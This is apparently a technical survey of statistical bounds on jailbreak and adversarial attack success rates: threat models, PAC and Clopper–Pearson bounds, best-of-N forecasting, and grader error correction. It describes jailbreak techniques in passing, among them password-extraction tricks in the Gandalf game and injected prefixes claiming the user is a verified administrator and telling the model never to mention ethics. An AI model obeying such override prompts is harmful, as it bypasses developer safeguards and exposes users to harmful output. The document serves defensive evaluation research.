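# Generalisation bounds for adversarial robustness against held-out attack families, and how tight they are in practice

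## Attack success rates, attack families and what a bound promises

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Developers usually train the model, or a filter around it, on known attacks and then measure how often those attacks still succeed, but attackers may try others. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases its developers measured. A new case may be a new input under a familiar attack, or a kind of attack that nobody trained against. Most of the theory was developed for image classifiers, and researchers have since tried to extend it to language models.

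### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives roughly this definition in its glossary. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the classifier's error, then moved every pixel slightly in that direction. The change matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, too small for a person to notice. According to OpenAI's 2017 account of the demonstration, the classifier then took the panda for a gibbon with high confidence.

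These attacks work partly because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. Training on images perturbed this way makes a network more robust to the same attack. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

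A jailbreak is a prompt intended to get around a developer's restrictions on a language model's output. The game Gandalf is a harmless version, in which the player tries to extract a secret word that the model has in its instructions and must guard (*Foundation Model Self-Play*, 2025). *Gandalf the Red* (2025) includes four attempts that the model refused. One player offers a rare wizard spell in exchange for the password, and another asks for it in ASCII codes, further scrambled with a simple cipher. The other two attempts are a claim that lives are at stake and a request for a story about wizards with dashes between the password's letters.

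In a serious jailbreak, the attacker wants help with something harmful rather than a password. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this as a process in which the attacker transforms a request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt, and a grader decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The grader may be a person, a rule or another model. It is part of the experiment, unlike a safety judge, which labels prompts or responses as part of a deployed defence.

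### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of targeted requests, on which an attack makes the model fail. These two shares can differ widely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates are usually the share of requests, despite the name, and that researchers differ on how many attempts they make per request.

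Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, include the number of attempts in their notation for attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the expected share of requests for which a single attempt succeeds, and ASR@N is the expected share for which at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1% and N = 392, this is 98%.

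The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. A team had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix to append to the request. The team sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and graded the most promising one, but graded only a single response for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had reached 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

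The average success rate per attempt does not determine the share of requests that eventually succeed. Suppose that every request has an independent 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt against one defence, while against a second defence, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. ASR@1 is 1% in both cases. After 392 attempts per request, 98% of requests have succeeded at least once against the first defence, but still only 1% against the second. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that simple text scrambling did worse than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate attack, on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

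Some researchers instead count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the reported success rate for the same attack can drop sharply when the requirement rises from one success to ten. A prompt that works half the time has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of working ten times in a row.

### Threat models and adversarial risk

A threat model is the set of changes to an input that an attacker is allowed to make. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, write it as a function N that assigns to each input x a set N(x) of permitted substitutes, which always includes x. A common threat model for images allows each pixel intensity to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

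Adversarial risk is the expected loss when each input is replaced by the worst one the threat model allows:

L_N(f) = E[ max over x' in N(x) of loss(f(x'), y) ]

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer for x, and the loss is a penalty, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum is the loss when the attacker makes the best permitted change to x, and the expectation E averages that loss over naturally occurring inputs. With the 0-or-1 penalty, L_N(f) is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change leads to an error. This includes inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack, because N(x) contains x.

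Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a typical large network, so researchers run an attack and record what it finds. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that this gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. The true risk can be far higher. The PixelDefend defence kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, under its original evaluation, but less than 10% under the stronger search by Uesato and colleagues. Another defence, on the larger ImageNet collection, fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs, held at 47% on CIFAR-10.

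Results have improved since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for the 8-step threat model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Its measured adversarial error is therefore 24.72%, and its adversarial risk is at least that high, aside from sampling error.

Language models have no agreed N(x). Xu and colleagues describe the attacker by access. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker can also read the model's parameters and gradients. Chouldechova and colleagues specify the criteria for success, a distribution over requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. One can still define N(x) as every prompt that a permitted transformation can produce from the request x, but no rule like "8 steps per pixel" marks where that set ends. This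 is one reason the image theory does not carry over directly.

### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method, such as optimised suffixes or role-play prompts. In the Gandalf game, bargaining for the password and asking for it in code would probably count as two families, while ten differently worded bargains would count as ten attempts within one family. A held-out family is one that the experimenter uses only for testing, not for training, tuning or threshold setting. A leave-one-family-out experiment holds out each family in turn.

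Experimenters choose where to draw the lines between attack families. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types by their dominant mechanism, including attacks guided by the model's internal signals, attacks written by another language model, attacks spread over several turns, and human-designed strategies. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also has seven families, but it puts impersonation and fictional scenarios in one and persuasion in another. Both would mostly fall under Xu and colleagues' human-designed strategies. If a developer trains a filter on impersonation prompts and tests it on persuasion, the test therefore uses a held-out family under the *Guarding the Guardrails* scheme, but mostly the same family under Xu and colleagues' scheme.

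### Three levels of sampling

An evaluation of a defence samples requests, attempts within an attack, and attack families, and the sample sizes at these levels can differ widely. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for grading jailbreaks, applies 11 jailbreak methods of five types to 60 malicious questions, which makes 660 prompts.

Such a dataset normally carries less information than 660 independent outcomes would. At a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way if all 660 outcomes were independent. If the 11 outcomes for each question always agreed, the dataset would carry no more information than 60 outcomes, and the margin would be about 13 points. The margin for real data will normally lie between these two values.

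Repeating attempts does not solve this, because it makes the estimate more precise only for the requests already tested. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, makes the corresponding distinction for AI benchmarks in general. It separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, which has wider intervals. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

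A statistical bound covers only the level at which the sampling was random. Attempts are random when the model's output or the attack involves chance. Requests are random if someone drew them from a defined population, which is often debatable for a hand-built list. Attack families are almost never random, because researchers use published attacks that suit their set-up. JailMeter, for instance, left out methods that change how the model generates text. A narrow interval computed from 660 prompts therefore gives no assurance about a sixth type of attack.

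### What a PAC bound promises

Most of the bounds in this field are PAC bounds, short for "probably approximately correct". For a training procedure that defends against a threat model S and produces the model f from m examples, Dai and colleagues write the promise as

P[ L_S(f) ≤ empirical L_S(f) + ε(m) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where empirical L_S(f) is the average worst-case loss on those same m examples.

The term ε(m) is the error allowance. If the model fails on 25% of its training examples under attack and ε(m) is 3 percentage points, then according to the bound its true failure rate under attack is at most 28%. The allowance has to account for the procedure having chosen f to do well on the same examples, and in useful bounds it shrinks as m grows.

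"Probably" here means with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. If δ is 5%, at most one dataset in twenty would produce a model that exceeds its limit. The 95% is not the chance of stopping the next attack.

The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet later and no example influences another. The guarantee holds however an attacker chooses x' from S(x), because the maximum already accounts for the worst x' in that set, chosen with full knowledge of the model. But it doesn't cover an attacker who uses an x' outside S(x), or who picks which requests x to send instead of drawing them from the distribution. People who jailbreak chatbots commonly do both.

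A bound is vacuous if it rules nothing out, as when it limits an error rate to at most 130%. It is tight if it lies close to the true value. If the true error is 5%, a bound of 60% is neither vacuous nor tight, and it is nearly useless for deciding whether to deploy a model. Dziugaite (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, noted that many learning bounds were vacuous for deep networks, and computed non-vacuous ones for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. These were PAC-Bayes bounds on ordinary error, with no attacker. Their penalty grows with the distance between the learned distribution over models and a distribution fixed before seeing the data.

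A bound's tightness is harder to check for adversarial risk than for ordinary error. Fresh test data give a direct estimate of ordinary error, but an attack on fresh data gives only a lower limit on adversarial risk. If the strongest known attack succeeds on 25% of inputs and the bound is 60%, the true risk could be anywhere between the two, so we can't tell how tight the bound is.

### The attack-shift gap and the sample gap

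Let S be the threat model that the developer trained against and T the one the model actually faces. The developer can measure the empirical L_S(f), or at least approximate it by running attacks, and wants to know L_T(f). Dai and colleagues split the difference in two:

L_T(f) − empirical L_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − empirical L_S(f)]

The first bracket is the attack-shift gap, which is how much the true risk changes when the attacks change. The second is the sample gap, which is how much the risk under the same attacks differs between new data and the data at hand. More data from the same source can shrink the sample gap but does not directly shrink the attack-shift gap, which would remain even if the developer knew L_S(f) exactly.

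Most published bounds limit only the sample gap, not the gap between performance under the training attack and performance under other attacks. When Dai and colleagues proposed a bound on this second gap, they knew of no earlier one, and they concede that theirs "can be quite loose". The second gap can easily be the larger. One of their image classifiers was right on 47.47% of test images under the attack it had trained against and on 2.48% under a union of several attacks.

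The sign of the attack-shift gap depends on how T relates to S. If T contains S, as when the pixel limit rises from 8 steps to 12, the attacker keeps every old option and gains new ones, so the gap cannot be negative. If T differs from S without containing it, the gap can have either sign. Dai and colleagues reserve "unforeseen" for the case where T contains S. Other researchers have used it for any attack left out of training, including attacks weaker than those the model trained on.

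Held-out jailbreak families are usually different from the training family, not necessarily stronger. A filter trained on optimised suffixes may have a lower ASR on role-play prompts simply because the role-play prompts tested are weak. In deployment, the attacker can use both. With the 0-or-1 penalty, the risk under the combined threat model is at least the larger of the two separate risks and at most their sum. If the true risk is 10% under suffixes and 4% under role-play, the attack-shift gap from suffixes to role-play is minus 6 percentage points, but an attacker who can use either succeeds on between 10% and 14% of requests.

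## Bounds from counting attacks on a fixed model

The simplest bounds on an attack success rate (ASR) come from counting. A developer finishes a model, fixes an attack, draws fresh requests at random from some population, and counts the successes. Since neither the model nor the attack depends on those requests, each request is like one toss of a biased coin whose unknown probability of heads is the true ASR. The true ASR is the share of requests in the population on which the attack succeeds. The calculation does not depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to an image classifier and a chatbot.

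### Hoeffding's bound and the exact binomial bound

Suppose the attack succeeds on x of n requests, so that the observed rate is p̂ = x/n. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the true rate p exceeds the observed one by t or more:

P[ p ≥ p̂ + t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

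p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 300 requests and δ = 5%, the square root is 7.1 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 7.1% after 0 successes and 11.1% after 12.

The allowance is the same for both counts because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the most variable case, a true rate of 50%. Counts vary much less when the true rate is near zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, takes advantage of this by using the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit is the rate p_U that solves

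Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p_U^k · (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = δ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing x or fewer successes if the true rate is p_U. For 12 successes in 300, the solution is 6.4%: at that true rate, only one sample in twenty would contain 12 successes or fewer. For no successes, the equation reduces to p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which gives 0.99% for 300 requests.

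| Successes | Requests | Observed ASR | Hoeffding 95% upper limit | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 22.3% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 300 | 4% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| 150 | 300 | 50% | 57.1% | 54.9% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error between its ends, and for 12 successes in 300 it runs from 2.1% to 6.9%.

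The choice of bound matters most for strong defences. To show that an ASR is below 1% when no attacks succeed, a developer needs 299 requests with the exact bound and nearly 15,000 with Hoeffding's. After zero successes, no valid 95% bound can be lower than the exact one. An attack with a true rate of 0.99% has a 5% chance of failing on all of 300 requests, so a rule that gave a lower limit after 300 failures would have less than 95% coverage for some true rates.

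The attack may search, rewrite and retry within each request, as long as the developer fixes the whole procedure in advance and counts each request once. But a developer who patches the filter after looking at the 300 results needs 300 new requests, or one of the weaker bounds that allow for reusing training data. Testing several attacks also raises the limit for each one. If ten attacks each fail on all 300 requests, setting δ to 0.5% for each is enough for all ten limits to hold together with 95% probability. Each limit then rises from 1.0% to 1.75%.

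Both bounds apply to the success rate recorded by the grader, which can differ from the true rate if the grader makes errors. They also cover only the attack tested, which is a sample of one attack family.

### Repeated attempts are not new requests

Suppose the 300 outcomes come from 30 requests with ten attempts each, and every attempt fails. The upper limit is again 1.0% if the outcomes are independent, but it rises to 9.5%, the limit for 0 successes in 30, if the ten attempts on a request always have the same outcome. An all-zero result can't rule out the second case, because it gives no information about how correlated the outcomes on each request are.

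One safe option is to compute the share of successful attempts for each request and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 30 shares, since it covers any independent values between 0 and 1. With 12 successes, the upper limit is 26%, compared with 11% for 300 independent requests.

A less cautious correction uses the design effect, a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish that appears in *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models:

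design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of attempts per request and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes on the same request. The effective sample size is the number of outcomes divided by the design effect. *The Great Pretender* runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and computes its intervals as if these were 5,000 independent trials. At an ASR of 50%, the margin is about ±1.4 percentage points. If ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 1,667 and the margin ±2.4 points. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

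Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on DROP, an ordinary reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, tripled when the calculation grouped questions by passage. Attack datasets can have even more repetition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. For one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

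Test prompts made by translating the same seed request or putting it in different jailbreak templates are not independent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) therefore computes its intervals by resampling whole seeds 2,000 times, keeping all the prompts from each seed together. The intervals are still wide for the English-only results, which rest on at most 200 seeds.

Extra attempts help a little, by reducing the randomness in each request's score. Miller works out a case in which the requests' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Making two attempts per request instead of one cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, and making six cuts it by five ninths. The most that extra attempts can cut is two thirds. The remaining third comes from which requests were sampled, and adding requests can shrink it towards zero.

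### Fixing the request and sampling something else

Repeated attempts do count as independent trials if the question is about a single request. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to repeated outputs for one fixed prompt, to bound the probability that this prompt yields a harmful output. In their example, the model gave no harmful outputs at a moderate randomness setting, so the lower limit stayed at zero however many samples they drew. At a higher setting, it gave four.

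Searching the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adding up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them gives a useful lower bound on the probability of harm, even when harmful outputs are rare. Unlike a confidence interval, this bound holds with certainty, provided the classifier that labels outputs is right. However, developers usually want an upper bound.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and computing a guaranteed interval for a model's behaviour on it. In the paper's privacy experiment, the model is given text from the Enron email collection and asked to complete a person's email address. A response is safe if it doesn't reveal the private address. The experiment keeps each of ten such requests fixed and samples 50 jailbreak prefixes for it. Every prefix starts from the same hand-written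 text, which tells the model that it is restoring a damaged database. The program then inserts a random selection of helper instructions from a list, in random order, between the sentences of that text. One of these tells the model never to mention ethics, and another says that the user is a verified administrator.

For each sampled prompt, a separate tool called Beaver computed lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe response over everything the model could output. Chaudhary and colleagues then combined the 50 pairs of limits using the empirical Bernstein bound, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes account of how much the values vary. The resulting 95% intervals for the probability of a safe response were wide:

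| Model | Average interval over ten requests | Narrowest interval | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% to 90% | 32 points | 91 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% to 76% | 21 points | 46 points |

Much of the width for Qwen3 comes from the small sample. The margin in the empirical Bernstein bound is

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the sampled values. Chaudhary and colleagues set δ to 2.5% for each end of the interval. With n = 50, the second term is 20.9 points even if all the sampled values are identical, and this is exactly the width of six of the ten Qwen3 intervals. Hoeffding's bound would have given a slightly smaller margin, 19.2 points. Around 200 prefixes per request would bring the second term down to 5 points. More prefixes would help less with Llama, where Beaver's own limits were often far apart.

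The intervals put Qwen3's probability of a safe response at no more than 21% on three of the ten requests. But they can't show that the jailbreaks caused the leaks, because for every request the interval with jailbreaks overlaps the one without. The intervals also depend heavily on the choice of output distribution. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one ordinary response per prompt instead of using Beaver, the interval for the probability of a safe response was 94% to 99% for both models.

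The guarantee covers new prefixes from the same program when they are attached to the same request, but not a differently worded database story or any other jailbreak method.

### Success within N attempts

An attacker who can retry cares about ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an exact bound on this rate too. The developer makes N attempts on each request, records one success or failure per request, and applies the formula with the number of requests as the sample size.

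*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how few trials this can leave. Llama 2 7B received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. A grader based on the Qwen3 model found at least one success on 25 of the 50 requests. (A cruder grader that only checks for refusal phrases counted all 50.) The 5,000 responses give only 50 independent outcomes, so the exact 95% interval for ASR@100 runs from 36% to 64%. Even this interval assumes that the 50 requests are a random sample, but they are a subset of a standard benchmark with near-duplicates removed.

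Direct testing becomes expensive as N grows, since 300 requests at 1,000 attempts each means 300,000 responses to generate and grade. It would be convenient to test each request once and calculate the rest. If attempts on a given request are independent and equally likely to succeed, then

ASR@1 ≤ ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N

The upper end of the range applies when all requests are equally easy, and the lower end when each request either always succeeds or never does. After 0 successes in 300 single attempts, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of at least one success is 1.0% for one attempt, 9.5% for ten, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The limit for 300 attempts is nearly uninformative, although the true figure could still be below 1%. Narrowing the range without more testing requires an assumption about how success rates vary between requests.

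### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

Feng and colleagues make such an assumption in their estimator, SABER. They suppose that each request has its own per-attempt success rate θ and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The two parameters α and β determine its shape. When α is well below 1, many requests have success rates close to zero.

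Feng and colleagues start with n attempts on each of K requests and estimate α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each request. Using the observed success rates directly would give a request that withstood 100 attempts a rate of exactly zero, which implies that no number of further attempts would succeed. Under the fitted distribution, such a request probably has a small positive rate.

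A request with rate θ withstands N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests still standing:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [ Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N) ] ≈ [ Γ(α+β) / Γ(β) ] · N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation on the right is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by the same factor, 10^(−α). Feng and colleagues mostly use a version that starts from the measured ASR@n, so that only α has to come from the fit:

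ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

The forecast depends heavily on α. Suppose an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts. For ADV-LLM, an attack that writes suffixes, the fitted α against GPT-4.1-mini was 0.16 with one of the two graders. The share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded would then shrink from 40% to 28% by the thousandth attempt, for an ASR@1000 of 72%. For Jailbreak-R1, an attack that rewrites the request, α was 0.99 with the same model and grader, and the ASR@1000 from the same starting point would be 96%.

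To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, for every combination of three attacks, two models and two graders. They then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was 6.05 points, for text scrambling against GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.54% and the measured value was 88.59%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so a defender relying on them would underestimate the risk.

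This is strong evidence that the method extrapolates well over a tenfold range for these attacks. But its predictions are still forecasts, and no theorem bounds their error if the Beta assumption fails. In statistical tests of that assumption, nine combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. SABER can produce confidence intervals, but they account only for uncertainty in the fitted parameters and assume the Beta shape is correct. That shape also implies that attacks on every request eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which attacks on some requests never succeed, but 100 failed attempts can't establish that a request is one of these.

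The average error of 1.66 points also leaves out most of the uncertainty about new requests, because the forecasts and the measured values come from the same 159 requests. If those were a random sample from a wider population, an ASR@1000 of 75% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even with perfect extrapolation. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model on only 40 of the requests and forecast the result for the full set, the average error rose to 2.9 points. In their simulation, a fixed total of 10,000 attempts gave the most precise estimate of α when spread over about 1,000 requests, with ten attempts each. Miller likewise describes adding questions as the simplest way to make an estimate more precise.

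### Whether success follows a power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. Biroli made 10,000 randomly altered attempts on each of 400 harmful requests and measured how quickly the share of requests not yet broken fell as attempts increased. The exponent, which would be constant under a power law, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

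Biroli instead proposes that the logarithm of the per-attempt success rate roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This gives fewer almost unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution does, so the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. A power law fitted to the first hundred attempts will then underestimate later success. Feng and colleagues leave open why their forecasts tended to be too low, but this may be part of the reason.

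Biroli fitted both models to data from up to 100 altered versions of each request and extrapolated to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the bell-curve forecast of the surviving share was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Biroli's model also did better on requests left out of the fit. But on the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only once fewer than one request in a thousand survived. Biroli's fit also used 300 responses for each altered prompt, far more data than the 100 attempts per request in Feng and colleagues' main test.

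Success might also grow faster than either model predicts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found roughly power-law behaviour for harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. When they added optimised suffixes, the surviving share on some weaker models fell exponentially. They describe both cases with one formula for k attempts:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

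The exponential factor appears when even the most resistant request has a success rate above some fixed minimum. If that minimum were 1% per attempt, at most 0.004% of requests would be expected to withstand 1,000 attempts. If some requests had rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ would be zero and only the power law would remain.

Biroli argues that a limited set of test requests can produce the same exponential pattern by itself. After enough attempts, the surviving share depends almost entirely on the hardest request in the set, and the chance that any single request survives falls exponentially. Biroli checked this by taking random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its own hardest request largely determined the surviving share, which happened later in larger subsets. This explains the pattern in Biroli's data, but it may not explain all of Halder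 and colleagues' results. Biroli's main attack adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and an optimised suffix could well raise the success rate on even the hardest requests.

All three models therefore depend on how many requests have success rates very close to zero, the quantity a small benchmark measures worst. If one request in a thousand is nearly unbreakable, a random set of 159 requests has an 85% chance of containing no such request.

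## Errors in measuring attack success

When an attack has no recorded successes on 300 requests, the 95% upper limit of 1.0% applies only to the success rate the grader reports. The true rate may be higher if the grader misses successful attacks, or lower if it counts failed ones as successes. Testing more requests makes the estimate of the reported rate more precise but does not correct the grader's errors.

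### How grader errors change the reported rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it reports success when the attack succeeded, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it reports success when the attack failed. If the true ASR is p, the expected reported rate r is

r = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

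When successes are rare, almost every response is a failure, so false positives can easily outnumber real successes.

*JailMeter* includes a test of existing graders on 330 responses that people had labelled. One of these graders used GPT-4o-mini with the judging prompt from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark. Its accuracy was 79.70%, and its recall, which is another name for the TPR, was 80.82%. Its precision, the share of reported successes that were real, was only 52.68%. The people had counted 73 successes, so these figures imply that the grader caught 59 of them and also reported success on 53 of the 257 failures. Its FPR was therefore 20.6%. If the true ASR were 2%, this grader would on average report

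0.02 × 0.808 + 0.98 × 0.206 ≈ 21.8%

or about eleven times the true rate.

That calculation assumes responses like those in the test set, which was deliberately difficult. JailMeter sent 660 jailbreak prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded responses with refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", because most graders handle those easily. Against a strong defence, most responses would be refusals. Suppose 90% are refusals, the grader never mistakes these for successes, and the true ASR is still 2%. The remaining 8% are failures without a refusal, and the reported rate would be about 3.3%.

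Accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. Two other graders in the same test missed all 73 successes, yet one of them was still 77.88% accurate, the same as a grader that called every response a failure.

### Correcting the estimate

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for imperfect medical tests:

p = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

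Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model graders in general. The two error rates come from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses labelled by both people and the grader. Since these rates are themselves estimates, they add to the uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is

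[ r(1 − r)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of test responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of successes and failures in the calibration set.

With the HarmBench figures, the correction brings a reported 21.8% back to 2%. But the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points with 300 test responses, and still 8 points with unlimited test responses, because the calibration set has only 257 failures. Cutting the margin to 1 point would take nearly 17,000 labelled failures, whereas people could get the same precision by labelling about 750 test responses directly. So when successes are rare and the grader is this poor, direct labelling is better. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and found none accurate enough to beat direct labelling, though one was on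 an easier benchmark.

An upper limit on the true success rate p requires less information than an estimate, because it doesn't depend on the FPR. The reported rate r is at least p × TPR, so p is at most r/TPR. If the grader detects 80.8% of successes, a limit of 1.0% on the reported rate becomes a limit of 1.2% on the true rate. If it detects only a quarter, the limit is about 4%. The developer still needs a reliable lower limit on the TPR, which requires a sample of real successes, and these are scarce when the defence is good.

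*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the true failure rate is below a chosen threshold α. It converts α into a threshold for the reported rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, then lowers that threshold to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the grader. The test is designed to pass an unsafe model no more often than a chosen error rate, such as 5%. With the HarmBench figures and 10,000 graded responses, an α of 5% converts to 23.6%, and the allowance lowers this to 19.6%. A model that never failed would have an average reported rate of 20.6%, so it would fail this test more often than not.

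### Agreement between graders and people

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders from recent jailbreak research on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailMeter's set has 330 responses, and JailbreakQR has 400, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. Five of the graders are procedures that a language model carries out, and Mu used the same Qwen model for all five. The sixth was HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier, not the GPT-4o-mini version described above.

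JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, matched human judgements most closely. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on the JailMeter set, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second on both, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. The HarmBench classifier was third. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5% on the JailMeter set, but more than a third of the attacks it marked as successful there had failed.

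JADES and JailMeter each introduced one of the two datasets, so each paper's grader and labels may reflect similar ideas of success. This doesn't explain JADES's lead, since it also came first on JailMeter's dataset. But even JADES would inflate a low ASR. If its FPR were 3.9% on a new test, a defence that stopped every attack would appear to have an ASR of 3.9%.

A grader's error rates also depend on the language model it uses. When the JailMeter team ran StrongREJECT on the JailMeter set, its recall was 25.71% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with the more capable GPT-5.1. Mu's accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) imply a recall of about 89% with the Qwen model. A developer can therefore apply a published error rate for StrongREJECT only if they use the same underlying model, and probably only if they grade the same kinds of responses.

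Mu promises in the abstract to measure consistency across attack families, but the results combine all the attacks in each dataset. They therefore don't show whether JADES is equally accurate on, say, coded requests and role-play.

### Errors that differ between attack families

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit based on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four models under five attack methods, including plain requests, optimised suffixes and prompts refined by another language model. The researchers tested four graders on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pair of model and attack. The graders' accuracy varied with the attack and the model, and on average was only slightly better than chance.

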